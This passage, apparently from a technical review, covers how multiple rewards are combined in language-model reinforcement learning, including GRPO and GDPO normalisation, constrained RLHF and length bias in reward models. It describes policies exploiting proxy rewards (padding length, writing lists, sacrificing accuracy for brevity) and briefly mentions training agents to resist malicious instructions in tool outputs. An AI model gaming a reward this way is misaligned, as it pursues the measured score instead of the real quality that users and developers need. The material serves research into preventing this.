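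Some targets also can't be reached with any fixed weights. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of a constrained problem whose best policy no linear combination of the rewards can produce. Suppose a policy can write only A or C and has to stay within the length limit at least half the time. Its best option is to write each answer half the time. But the weighted sum is highest if the policy always writes A when $\lambda$ is below 1, or always writes C when $\lambda$ is above 1. At exactly 1, every mixture scores the same. A KL penalty reduces this problem in language model training because it makes one particular mixture the best at each value of $\lambda$.

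Constraints can also make training unstable. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a simulated agent that was given an impossible constraint, never to touch the ground. The multiplier for that constraint kept growing until training broke down and performance collapsed. Normalising the multipliers kept training stable. A language model could run into the same problem if its developer required an accuracy that it could not reach. *Towards Emotionally Intelligent and Responsible Reinforcement Learning*, however, claims that its approach ensures stable convergence.

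### Making further gains worth less

A weighted sum pays the same amount for each additional point on an aspect, no matter how good the response already is. Wang and colleagues change this by transforming each reward before adding it. They choose a reference response for each prompt that counts as good enough, with reward $r^{\text{ref}}$, and replace a response's reward $r$ with

$$u = \log \sigma(r - r^{\text{ref}}), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

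Under the Bradley–Terry model, $\sigma(r - r^{\text{ref}})$ is the probability that a rater would prefer the response over the reference, so $u$ is the logarithm of that probability. When $r$ is well below $r^{\text{ref}}$, $u$ rises almost one for one with $r$, but it flattens out above $r^{\text{ref}}$ and never exceeds zero.

Suppose one response beats the reference with probability 0.99 and another beats it with probability 0.999. Most people would hardly notice the difference, and a learned reward model probably can't measure it reliably. With a KL weight of 1, optimal training on the original rewards would still multiply the odds of writing the second response instead of the first by about 10, while training on the transformed rewards would multiply them by only about 1.01.

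The transformation also changes how aspects combine. For example, a balanced response might beat the references on helpfulness and harmlessness with a probability of 0.9 each, while a lopsided one has probabilities of 0.45 and 0.99. Their original rewards have the same sum. The transformed rewards are logarithms of these probabilities, so adding them is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. The product is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for the balanced response, 1.8 times the lopsided response's 0.45 × 0.99 ≈ 0.45. If raters judge the two aspects independently, each product is the probability that the response beats the references on both.

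The transformation doesn't make correctness more important than format. Suppose an answer in the earlier example has a 0.9 probability of beating the reference on each check it passes and a 0.1 probability on each check it fails. A, B and C all get 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081, and D gets 0.001. Unlike the plain product, this still separates D from the others, but the wrong answer C again ties with the correct ones. The developer adjusts the references instead of weights. With a lower reference for format, the reward for improving format would level off sooner, leaving more of the incentive on correctness.

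Wang and colleagues tested the method on conversations that human raters had compared for helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained a small PaLM 2 model with PPO and measured how often its responses beat the starting model's median response on both qualities. The transformed rewards did better than the best of nine weighted sums, including when the policy had moved only slightly from its starting point. The gain at that stage probably came from a better balance between the two qualities, because there was little reward hacking. When the policy moved further, the weighted sum's results got worse and the gap widened. In separate runs that trained on one quality at a time, the transformation also made the model less likely to write lists or tell users to consult a professional, habits that the reward models gave higher scores to.

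The combined test calls for caution, partly because it counted only responses that were better on both qualities, which is what the method optimises. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same preference data, so it may have shared some of the training rewards' biases. The choice of reference also mattered a great deal, and the transformation did worse than the original reward when the reference was fixed at zero for every prompt.

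The results may not carry over fully to GRPO. When every rollout in a group is far above the reference, the transformation makes the differences between their scores tiny, but GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation, which enlarges them again. This would largely remove the protection against chasing small gains on a single aspect, but it would keep the balance between aspects, because that balance affects which rollouts score higher.

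### Stopping at the end of a reward's useful range

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, use constraints to deal with the same problem. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) They start from the observation that each reward model is a useful guide only up to a certain score. If $\theta_i$ is that score for aspect $i$, one way to write the problem is to maximise the sum of the average rewards while keeping each $\mathbb{E}[r_i]$ at or below $\theta_i$. With a multiplier for each limit, the objective becomes

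$$\sum_i (1-\lambda_i)\,\mathbb{E}[r_i] + \sum_i \lambda_i \theta_i.$$

Each aspect now has a weight of $1-\lambda_i$, which is 1 while the aspect is safely within its range. The weight falls when the aspect's average goes over the limit, and it can become negative, which pushes the score back down. These limits apply to averages, whereas the log-sigmoid transformation applies to each response separately. A policy could therefore respect a limit by scoring far too high on some prompts and far too low on others.

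The limits are hard to find because the proxy reward doesn't show where it stops being useful. Wang and colleagues point out that finding them requires checks against the true quality. Moskovitz and colleagues therefore added a search that adjusts the limits during a single training run, and reported better evaluation results from keeping each reward within its range.

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reported less favourable results for the constrained method. It used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement and trained three smaller proxy models to imitate it. It then trained Alpaca-7B on the proxy scores with several methods, including the constrained one. The constraint kept the proxy score near its limit, but the large model's score kept changing, so the same proxy score can evidently correspond to different levels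 of quality at different points in training. The constrained method also showed the instability typical of Lagrange multipliers. The paper's own method, which lowers the estimated value of text unlike the reward model's training data, got the highest scores from the large model. Each constrained run used a single learned reward, so the comparison did not test how well constraints balance several rewards.

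### Aspects left out of the score

These rules can combine only the aspects that a developer has chosen to measure. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses what happens to the aspects left unmeasured. In its model, a person cares about $L$ attributes of the world, but the proxy reward depends on fewer than $L$ of them. The attributes share limited resources, so they cannot all increase indefinitely.

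If optimisation settles, every omitted attribute must be at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, lowering it slightly would free resources, and spending them on a measured attribute would raise the proxy reward, so optimisation would not have finished.

Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but reward only the first two. The squares of the four values can sum to at most 100. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 and the other two at 7, for a total value of 16. As optimisation moves resources to the rewarded attributes, the total first rises, reaching 20 when all four are at 5. It then falls to about 14, below its starting value, when revenue and engagement are at 7.1 and the other two are at zero.

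The loss in this example is limited, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that it can be arbitrarily large under certain conditions. Optimisation must continue until the proxy reward approaches its maximum or grows without limit, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Moving far from the current state in any direction must also lead to a state that is impossible or undesirable. This last condition holds, for example, when each attribute has diminishing returns.

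These conditions only partly fit language model training. A length limit does create a shared resource, since each sentence about one thing leaves less room for another. But some aspects don't compete, since an answer can be correct, clear and in the right format at once. In the theoretical model, more of a measured attribute also always increases the proxy reward, whereas a format check gives no further reward once the response passes. Developers usually stop training long before the proxy reaches its maximum, and a KL penalty limits how far the policy can move. The result is therefore better read as a warning about optimising an open-ended reward for a long time than as a prediction about every training run.

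Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also describe two ways to avoid the loss. The first is for the optimiser to hold every omitted attribute constant, so that any gain in a suitable proxy is a real gain. This is hard to arrange when nobody has listed those attributes. The second is to keep changing the proxy so that it always covers the attributes that currently matter most. This works if the optimiser doesn't waste resources and moves slowly enough for people to respond. The checklist researchers did something similar on a small scale when they added a requirement to address the request directly. However, adding an attribute to the reward does not guarantee that the attribute will improve. In the runs that *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* examined, conciseness declined even though it was part of the rubric.

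## How normalisation changes the weight of each reward

A developer who adds a correctness score and a length score with equal weights does not necessarily give them equal influence on training. The reason lies in how GRPO normalises the total. If $s_{ij}$ is rollout $i$'s score on aspect $j$ and $\bar s_j$ is the group's average on that aspect, the advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{\sum_j w_j\,(s_{ij} - \bar s_j)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

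Each aspect of the reward matters only through how its scores differ from the group average. If every rollout has the right format, the format score has no effect, however large its weight. When the scores vary, an aspect adds a spread of $w_j\sigma_j$ to the total, where $w_j$ is its weight and $\sigma_j$ is the standard deviation of its scores within the group.

Suppose the policy writes 16 answers to a hard problem, of which one is correct and eight are within the length limit. The standard deviations are 0.24 for correctness and 0.50 for length. If the two scores are roughly independent, length accounts for about four-fifths of the variance in the totals, so most of the update from this group concerns length. A reward with a wider scale can also dominate the total. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three rewards in which the one on the largest scale supplies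 91 per cent of the variance of the total.

In some groups the weight has no effect. Suppose none of the 16 answers is correct and half are within the limit. Only the length reward varies, so its weight appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the advantage and cancels. The short answers get an advantage of +1 and the long ones −1, whether length has a weight of 1 or 0.01.

### Normalising each reward before adding

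Adding the rewards first can also give different combinations of scores the same advantage. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, show this with two rollouts and two rewards, each 0 or 1. If the rollouts' totals are 0 and 1, their advantages are −0.707 and +0.707. If the totals are 0 and 2, the advantages are the same, although the better rollout now meets both requirements instead of one. (These figures use the sample standard deviation, which divides by one less than the number of rollouts. Dividing by the number of rollouts would give ±1 in both cases.)

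Their method, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), changes the order of operations:

1. For each reward separately, subtract the group's mean and divide by the group's standard deviation.
2. Add the results for each rollout, with weights if some aspects matter more than others.
3. Subtract the mean of these sums over the whole batch of prompts, and divide by their standard deviation.

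Before the last step, the advantage is

$$A_i = \sum_j w_j\,\frac{s_{ij} - \bar s_j}{\sigma_j}.$$

With totals of 0 and 1, only one reward differs between the two rollouts, so the result is still ±0.707. With totals of 0 and 2, both rewards differ and each contributes ±0.707, for a total of ±1.414. The last step keeps this two-to-one ratio but stops the advantages from growing as developers add rewards. Without this step, some of Liu and colleagues' runs failed to converge. MO-GRPO (2025) used a similar idea earlier, reweighting rewards according to their variances, as Hu and colleagues describe it.

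In the two-rollout case, GDPO changes only how strongly one prompt counts relative to another, because GRPO already favours the better rollout in both pairs. In larger groups, it can also change the ranking of rollouts within a group. Dividing by $\sigma_j$ makes success on an aspect worth more when few rollouts achieve it. Suppose one of four answers is correct but too long, two are wrong but short, and one is wrong and too long. GRPO gives the first three an advantage of +0.58 each. GDPO gives the correct answer +0.73 and the two short ones +0.42 each.

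But GDPO gives more credit for meeting a criterion that few answers in the group meet, and that criterion is not always correctness. If two answers are correct but too long, one is wrong but short, and one is both wrong and too long, the wrong short answer gets +0.73 and the correct ones get +0.42 each.

GDPO also leaves some ties in place. Suppose three rollouts score 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on another, so that every total is 1. The two normalised rewards are exact opposites, so with equal weights they cancel and every advantage is zero. Liu and colleagues, who describe this example, state instead that GDPO gives these rollouts non-zero advantages.

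The same happens with answers A to D from the previous section, where A and B are correct, C is wrong but passes both other checks, and D fails everything. Exactly two answers pass each check, so every normalised score is +1 or −1. A, B and C each pass two checks and fail one, so their scores sum to +1, while D's sum to −3. C therefore still has the same advantage as A and B, even though it is wrong.

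Gating, which counts format and length only when the answer is correct, separates A and B from C and D. Only A gets credit for format, and only B for length. A's normalised rewards sum to 1 + 1.73 − 0.58 = +2.15, and B's sum is the same. C and D both get −2.15.

### Dropping the standard deviation

A simpler remedy is to subtract the group's mean without dividing by its standard deviation. Liu and colleagues note that the GRPO variant Dr. GRPO and DeepSeek-V3.2 both do this, originally to reduce a bias related to question difficulty. In the two-rollout case, it gives ±0.5 for totals of 0 and 1 and ±1 for totals of 0 and 2, so it distinguishes the two pairs, as GDPO does.

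Liu and colleagues compared the three methods on tool calling, in which a model writes a structured request to an outside program. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 4,000 examples for 100 steps, with four rollouts per prompt. The format reward was 1 if the output had all the required fields in the right order and 0 otherwise. The correctness reward ran from −3 to 3 and compared the tool names, parameter names and parameter values with those in a reference call. The results are averages over five training runs:

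| Training method | Accuracy (%) | Correct format (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 4.7 |
| GRPO | 30.2 | 76.3 |
| GRPO without the standard deviation | 29.3 | 0 |
| GDPO | 32.8 | 80.7 |

Without dividing by the standard deviation, the policy learned to choose tools nearly as well as with standard GRPO but never learned the format. Liu and colleagues attribute this to unstable training. A more specific cause may be that the two rewards have different ranges. If a group has four equally accurate calls and two are in the right format, standard GRPO gives them advantages of ±1. Without the division, they get ±0.5, while a group with two fully correct and two fully wrong calls gets ±3. Prompts where only the format varies therefore contribute very little to the batch's update.

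Dividing by the standard deviation seems to matter less with a single reward. Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026) show in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* that it acts as an adaptive step size. When the reward is 0 or 1, the standard deviation is largest for problems that the policy solves half the time, so dividing by it gives relatively more weight to problems that the policy almost always or almost never solves. In their mathematics experiments, this helped a model with 1.5 billion parameters but made no statistically distinguishable difference at 7 billion. The complete failure on format may therefore depend on combining rewards with very different ranges.

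The 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 gained less from GDPO. Its accuracy was 40.9 per cent with GDPO, compared with 39.2 with GRPO, and its format was correct 82.2 per cent of the time, compared with 81.6.

### When one reward is easier than another

The mathematics experiments used two competing rewards, 1 point for a correct answer and 1 point for staying within 4,000 tokens. Liu and colleagues trained three reasoning models for 500 steps on about 40,000 competition problems, with 16 rollouts per problem.

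With DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, both GRPO and GDPO brought the length reward close to its maximum within about 100 steps, while the correctness reward fell. A policy can meet a length limit on any problem by stopping sooner, but it has to learn to solve problems within that limit. Correctness later recovered, more so with GDPO. After about 400 steps of GRPO, correctness began to fall again and the longest responses in each batch grew sharply, while GDPO training remained stable.

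In *SAW*, He, Bi and colleagues (2026) trained a model on the same tool-calling task with GRPO. The correctness reward rose first and levelled off by about step 30. The format reward stayed near zero until then and rose afterwards, although including the right fields sounds easier than choosing the right tool. The correctness reward had a range six times as wide as the format reward, which may have helped it rise first.

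The table gives accuracy on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, with the share of responses over 4,000 tokens in brackets:

| Model | Before training (%) | GRPO (%) | GDPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8 (91.5) | 23.1 (10.8) | 29.4 (6.5) |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4 (85.6) | 50.2 (2.1) | 53.1 (0.2) |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7 (71.3) | 54.6 (2.5) | 56.9 (0.1) |

GDPO did better than GRPO on both measures for all three models, but every model scored lower than before training. Part of the drop came from having to write shorter responses, since the untrained models went over the length limit on most of theirs. Qwen3-4B-Instruct's score fell by nearly 7 points.

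Liu and colleagues' results on the other four mathematics benchmarks are mixed, although they say that GDPO consistently outperforms GRPO. GRPO was 0.2 to 0.9 points more accurate on MATH and Olympiad Bench for the 7B model and on AMC and Minerva for Qwen3-4B-Instruct. GDPO had fewer responses over the limit in every case. The researchers sampled 16 answers to each AIME problem, but AIME has only 30 problems a year, so a difference of 3 points amounts to about one problem.

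### Lower weights and gates

If the policy gives up accuracy for brevity, the obvious correction is to give length less weight. Liu and colleagues tried this with the 7B model, then replaced the length reward with a gated one that pays only for correct answers. These are the AIME results:

| Training method | Length reward | Length weight | Accuracy (%) | Over the limit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
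| None | – | – | 55.4 | 85.6 |
| GDPO | Ungated | 1 | 53.1 | 0.2 |
| GDPO | Ungated | 0.5 | 53.8 | 0.8 |
| GDPO | Ungated | 0.25 | 54.7 | 3.9 |
| GDPO | Gated | 1 | 57.7 | 12.3 |
| GRPO | Gated | 1 | 53.3 | 29.2 |
| GRPO | Gated | 0.25 | 56.8 | 51.2 |

Halving the weight of the length reward changed little. With GRPO, the share of responses over the limit rose from 2.1 to 2.3 per cent. When the policy gets a problem wrong whether its answer is short or long, the short answer still scores higher. Under GRPO, normalisation also cancels the weight completely in groups where only length varies.

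The gate stops rewarding short answers in groups with no correct ones, so the policy can use more tokens on hard problems until it starts to solve them. Accuracy with GDPO rose from 53.1 to 57.7 per cent, above the untrained model's score, while the share of responses over the limit rose from 0.2 to 12.3 per cent. On the other four benchmarks, the gate changed GDPO's accuracy by between −0.4 and +1.9 points.

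Gated GRPO with a length weight of 0.25 was more accurate on AIME than ungated GDPO at any weight tested, so gating can matter more for accuracy than the choice of normalisation. GDPO was better at keeping responses short. Averaged over all five benchmarks, gated GRPO with a weight of 0.25 scored 70.6 per cent, with 20.2 per cent of responses over the length limit. Gated GDPO with a weight of 1 scored 70.4 per cent, with 4.9 per cent of responses over the limit.

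Liu and colleagues also report that weights work more predictably after gating. With GRPO, the share of AIME responses over the limit rose steadily as they lowered the weight from 1 to 0.25. With GDPO, the share rose from 12.3 to 31.9 per cent as the weight fell from 1 to 0.75, and lower weights made little further difference. A developer who wanted 20 per cent would have to search for a weight between those two values.

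The next experiments were on programming, with one reward for the share of tests passed and a gated reward for length. GDPO passed more tests than GRPO on all four benchmarks, by 1.1 to 3.3 percentage points. This lead mostly disappeared when a third reward was added for code that runs without errors. GDPO was then slightly behind on two benchmarks, level on one and ahead on one, though it produced fewer errors and fewer overlong responses on all four. Under GDPO, adding the third reward reduced errors but lowered the pass rate on every benchmark, by up to 3.3 points. This reward had no gate, so a program that ran without errors but gave the wrong output still received it.

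### Comparisons by other researchers

Other groups have since compared the two orders of normalisation on different tasks. Hu and colleagues trained models to write code with seven rewards, including one for passing every test and one for speed. He and colleagues used two rewards for tool calling and two for summarising Reddit posts. In *BalCapRL*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) trained a model to describe images. In *Two is better than one*, Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026) trained on mathematics problems without using the answers.

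| Study | Task and model size | Measure | Added first | Normalised first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Coding, 0.5B | Problems solved (%) | 26.0 | 26.0 |
| Hu and colleagues | Coding, 1.5B | Problems solved (%) | 35.6 | 35.4 |
| Hu and colleagues | Coding, 3B | Problems solved (%) | 43.3 | 43.4 |
| Hu and colleagues | Coding, 7B | Problems solved (%) | 47.3 | 48.9 |
| He and colleagues | Tool calling, 1.5B | Accuracy (%) | 32.6 | 33.8 |
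| He and colleagues | Tool calling, 3B | Accuracy (%) | 36.3 | 35.6 |
| He and colleagues | Summaries, 1.5B | Judge's score out of 20 | 18.2 | 18.8 |
| Ye and colleagues | Image captions, 3B | DCScore | 38.0 | 52.0 |
| Joarder and colleagues | Arithmetic, 1.5B | Best accuracy (%) | 69.4 | 73.0 |

In coding, the two methods performed about equally well at three of the four model sizes. In tool calling, the larger model did slightly worse with GDPO, whereas Liu and colleagues found the reverse with the same model family and an earlier version of the benchmark. In the dementia-care study described earlier, GDPO led to fewer safety violations than GRPO.

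The arithmetic result comes from the best-controlled test, because Joarder and colleagues changed only the order of normalisation. One of their rewards, between 0 and 1, measures how many other rollouts reached the same final answer. The other, self-certainty, measures how confidently the model predicts each token and has a much larger scale. When they added the rewards before normalising, self-certainty dominated the gradient by roughly a factor of ten. But each result comes from a single training run, so part of the 3.6-point difference could be due to chance.

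Separate normalisation alone did not keep this training stable. Both runs in that comparison also used a penalty on the small share of tokens that drive the policy towards repetitive output. Without that penalty, a run with separately normalised rewards dropped from 56.6 to 1.1 per cent accuracy between steps 240 and 260.

The largest difference was in image captioning. Ye and colleagues reward three things: the share of a caption's claims that are correct and refer to something a person could point to in the image, the share of a reference caption's content that it covers, and the quality of its language. When they added these rewards before normalising, training lowered the model's DCScore, which measures correctness and completeness, from 43.3 to 38.0 and made its captions about a quarter shorter. Normalising first raised the score to 52.0 and made the captions about 50% longer than the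 untrained model's. Adding first may have done worse because a caption can avoid errors by claiming less, and the gain from this outweighed the reward for coverage.

The better result also depended on counting the language reward only when the caption was between half and twice the length of the reference. Without this condition, GDPO training also produced captions shorter than the untrained model's, and DCScore was 39.0. Raising the upper limit to three times the reference length lifted DCScore to 54.0, but the captions became much longer and did far worse in CapArena, which compares captions directly with one another.

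### When a reward is nearly learned

GDPO gives every reward the same spread within a group, including a reward that the policy has almost mastered. According to He and colleagues, the remaining differences on such a reward are mostly noise, and GDPO enlarges them. Suppose four rollouts score 0.90, 1.00, 0.95 and 0.95 on a nearly mastered aspect, and 0.5, 0, 0 and 0 on one that the policy is only starting to learn. The first rollout has the highest total, 1.40 against 1.00 for the second. After separate normalisation, its advantage is +0.32 and the second rollout's is +0.84, so training favours the second rollout for a lead of 0.10 on the nearly mastered aspect, even though it trails by 0.5 on the other.

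Their method, Stage-Aware Dynamic Weighting (SAW), gives more weight to rewards that still vary a lot relative to their average. It computes the coefficient of variation of each reward over the batch, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, and sets the weight of reward $k$ to

$$\omega_k = n\,\frac{\mathrm{CV}_k}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} \mathrm{CV}_l},$$

where $n$ is the number of rewards. If the four rollouts in the example were the whole batch, the coefficients would be about 0.04 and 1.73, and the weights 0.04 and 1.96. The first rollout would again come out well ahead.

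This formula gives a high coefficient to any reward with a low average, whether the policy is starting to learn it or can earn it only by luck. The coefficient also depends on where the reward's scale starts. The correctness reward in tool calling can be negative, so He and colleagues shift it up by about 3 points before computing the coefficient, which raises the mean and lowers the weight. They acknowledge this limitation.

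The measured gains are small. In tool calling, adding SAW to GDPO raised accuracy from 33.8 to 34.0 per cent for the 1.5B model and from 35.6 to 36.6 per cent for the 3B model. GRPO alone reached 36.3 per cent with the 3B model. For summaries, adding SAW raised the score from 18.8 to 19.1 out of 20, but the judge that gave these scores had also supplied the training rewards. SAW adds less than 3 per cent to training time. The experiments used only two rewards at a time.

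### Correlated rewards

Hu and colleagues address a different part of the calculation. The variance of a total is the sum of the covariances between every pair of rewards, including each reward with itself. When rewards rise and fall together, the total varies more and GRPO divides by a larger number. This reduces the advantages in groups whose rewards largely repeat one another, but a reward on a large scale can swamp the adjustment. CorrGRPO therefore replaces each covariance with the corresponding correlation, $\rho_{lm}$, which does not depend on scale:

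$$A_i = \frac{\sum_j w_j\,(s_{ij}-\bar s_j)}{\sqrt{\sum_l\sum_m \rho_{lm}}}.$$

Within a group, these advantages are always GRPO's multiplied by a positive constant, so the rollouts keep the same order and the same ties. The three checks on answers A to D happen to be uncorrelated, so the denominator is $\sqrt{3}$. A, B and C get +0.29 and D gets −0.87, half of what GRPO gives them. A reward on a large scale still dominates the numerator. With a single reward, the denominator is 1, which makes the method identical to GRPO without the division by the standard deviation.

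In the coding experiments, CorrGRPO solved more problems on average than GRPO or GDPO at every model size. For the 7B model it solved 51.5 per cent, compared with 48.9 for GDPO. The evidence from tool calling is weaker, because CorrGRPO was compared only with GRPO and one of the two test sets has just 80 examples. On that set, two of the three models gained only about one example each.

Hu and colleagues also trained agents to complete tasks while resisting malicious instructions hidden in the text their tools returned. On Agent Security Bench, a test from outside the training environment, a 7B model's combined score for usefulness and security was 42.0 before this training, 31.4 after training with GRPO and 47.9 after training with CorrGRPO.

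Both rewards in that experiment were 0 or 1 with equal weights, so a difference in scale probably doesn't explain the gain. When two such rewards vary equally, CorrGRPO's advantages are at most half the size of GRPO's. Any KL penalty keeps its original strength, so it holds the policy closer to its starting point. This could explain some of the improvement, and a GRPO run with a stronger KL penalty would help test this.

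## Why reward models favour long answers, and how length is separated from quality

A policy can learn to write longer answers even when no part of its reward measures length, because learned reward models tend to score long responses higher than their quality justifies. People who compare responses choose the longer one somewhat more often. The reward model learns to use length as a shortcut for predicting their choices, and reinforcement learning then amplifies the preference.

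*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured this chain from start to finish. Earlier studies had noticed that outputs grew during training but mostly dismissed the growth as a side effect of PPO. The researchers used PPO to train 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three sets of comparisons. WebGPT contains human judgements of long answers to general questions. Stack pairs answers to technical questions from Stack Exchange and uses upvotes as the preference. RLCD is a synthetic set in which a language model writes both responses to each prompt, with added instructions that make one of them worse, such as a request for unhelpful output.

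| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the preferred response is longer (%) | 55.7 | 59.6 | 63.1 |
| Reward model's accuracy (%) | 61.5 | 70 | 80 |
| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average length before PPO (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after PPO (tokens) | 230 | 257 | 94 |

The reward models depend strongly on length, even though the imbalance in the data is mild. On WebGPT, always picking the longer response would be right 55.7 per cent of the time, and the reward model beat that rule by less than 6 percentage points.

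The correlations were measured within sets of eight responses to the same prompt, and GRPO also compares responses within such sets. If the relation is roughly linear, a correlation of 0.72 means that a rollout one standard deviation longer than its group's average would get an advantage of +0.72 on average. Training would then push towards longer answers on most prompts, although the raters preferred them only slightly more than half the time. This can repeat as the policy's answers get longer, because the longest answers in each new group again score highest.

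The length imbalance was largest in RLCD, where no person chose between the responses, so human raters are not its only source. The imbalance in RLCD may arise because a model asked to be unhelpful tends to write less.

Singhal and colleagues tracked the difference between the reward model's scores for the two responses in each training pair to find out how the shortcut develops. For most pairs the difference stayed close to zero, so the model had learned little from them. Where the difference was large, the model usually favoured the longer response, even when that was the wrong choice. A small number of easy pairs in which the longer response won may therefore have strongly influenced training.

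Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, tested how much reward models use the prompt. They took six models trained on OpenAssistant, a set of human-rated conversations, and replaced each test prompt with a placeholder or an unrelated prompt. Accuracy stayed between 56 and 65 per cent, about the same as with the real prompts, and each model made the same choice as it had with the real prompt in at least 85 per cent of cases. Fluency or tidy formatting could explain some of this, but the scores also rose steadily with length in all three versions of the test.

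### How much of the improvement comes from length

A higher reward after training could come from better answers or simply from longer ones. To separate the two, Singhal and colleagues sorted responses into 20-token ranges and compared the average reward before and after training within each range. If range $b$ contains $n_b$ responses, the share of the gain that does not come from a shift in length is

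$$\frac{\sum_b n_b\,(\bar r_b^{\,\text{after}} - \bar r_b^{\,\text{before}})\,/\,\sum_b n_b}{\bar r^{\,\text{after}} - \bar r^{\,\text{before}}}.$$

This share was 2 per cent on WebGPT, 27 per cent on RLCD and 53 per cent on Stack. The WebGPT figure rests on few comparisons, because the trained policy rarely wrote answers as short as the original model's. A run with a stronger KL penalty had more overlap and gave 15 per cent. On Stack, the answers were already close to the maximum length before training, so there was less to gain by lengthening them. These shares describe where the extra reward came from, but don't show that the extra text was worthless, since a longer answer may contain more useful information.

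The study's best-known experiment removed the learned reward model altogether. The policy was rewarded only for getting close to a target length $L$:

$$r(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\mathrm{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|.$$

The targets were 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each method won against the supervised fine-tuned model, with average length in brackets. Simulated annotators built on OpenAI models judged the comparisons.

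| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the learned reward | 58 (230) | 58 (257) | 63 (94) |
| PPO with the length reward | 56 (118) | 59 (252) | 64 (98) |
| The same without a KL penalty | 53 (167) | 58 (248) | 51 (163) |
| Longest of eight untrained responses | 48 (141) | 57 (249) | 52 (117) |

With 500 test prompts per dataset, differences of one or two points could be due to chance, so the length reward did about as well as the learned one.

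Even if the judges also prefer long answers, that can't fully explain the result. On WebGPT and RLCD, the longest of eight responses from the model before reinforcement learning was longer than the length-trained policy's response, but did much worse. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty explains the difference. Repetitive padding is improbable under the reference model, so a policy kept close to that model must lengthen its answers with plausible, descriptive text. Results on WebGPT and RLCD were weak without the penalty, which is consistent with this explanation.

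The experiment is stronger evidence that these reward models are flawed than that long answers are better. It used small models and preference data from 2023 or earlier, and later reward models may depend less on length.

### Separating length inside the reward model

Balancing the training data seems the simplest remedy, but its results varied by dataset. Singhal and colleagues discarded comparisons until, for each size of length difference, the longer response was preferred as often as the shorter one. This worked well on Stack, where the correlation between reward and length dropped from 0.55 to −0.09. The resulting policy wrote 148 tokens on average instead of 257 and won 57 per cent of comparisons with the policy trained on the original data. On WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy fell to 52.6 per cent, barely above chance. On RLCD, the correlation was still 0.62 after balancing.

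*ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) keeps all the data and changes the reward model. An ordinary reward model is a language model with a final layer, or head, that turns its internal representation of the prompt and response into one score. ODIN has two heads. One produces a quality score $r^Q$ and the other a length score $r^L$, and their sum has to predict which response people preferred. With $y_w$ as the preferred response and $y_l$ as the other, the ranking loss is

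$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r^Q(y_w) + r^L(y_w) - r^Q(y_l) - r^L(y_l)\big)\Big].$$

This loss depends only on the sum, so it doesn't determine which head picks up the preference for length. A second loss does that:

$$\mathcal{L}_L = \big|\rho(r^Q, \ell)\big| - \rho(r^L, \ell),$$

where $\ell$ is the number of tokens and $\rho$ is the correlation across the batch. It reaches its minimum of −1 when the length score is perfectly correlated with length and the quality score is uncorrelated with it. A third loss, $\mathcal{L}_O = |W_Q W_L^\top|$, pushes the weights of the two heads towards being perpendicular, so that they use different directions in the representation. Setting the quality head's weights to zero would satisfy the correlation and orthogonality terms without learning anything, and ODIN prevents this by normalising the weights of both heads. The full loss is

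$$\mathcal{L}_R + \lambda_L\big[\mathcal{L}_L(y_w) + \mathcal{L}_L(y_l)\big] + \lambda_O\,\mathcal{L}_O,$$

with both coefficients set to 1.

After this training, the developer discards the length head and uses only $r^Q$ as the reward. The length head is still needed during training because some of the raters' choices depend on length, and the sum can account for those choices through $r^L$ without pulling $r^Q$ towards length.

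The experiments used 22,065 comparisons from OpenAssistant and a reward model built on Vicuna-7B. *ODIN* reports these results on held-out comparisons:

| Reward model | Correlation with length | Accuracy (%) | Accuracy when the preferred response is longer (%) | Accuracy when it is shorter (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.45 | 70.1 | 86.8 | 39.3 |
| ODIN without the orthogonality loss | −0.05 | 70.1 | 83.3 | 44.8 |
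| ODIN | −0.03 | 69.2 | 82.4 | 45.4 |

The correlation almost disappeared and accuracy fell by less than 1 point, but the last two columns show that ODIN still got the comparison wrong more often than right when people preferred the shorter response. People preferred the longer response in 66 per cent of the test pairs. Together, these figures imply that the ordinary model picked the longer response in about 78 per cent of pairs and ODIN in about 73 per cent.

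A near-zero correlation can coexist with such a strong preference because ODIN measures correlation across a batch of different prompts. If prompts that call for long answers generally receive lower scores, this can cancel out a tendency for longer responses to score higher within each prompt. This matters for GRPO, which subtracts each group's average and so keeps only the differences within a prompt. ODIN's loss does not directly control the relation between length and score within a prompt.

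### Comparing policies at the same length

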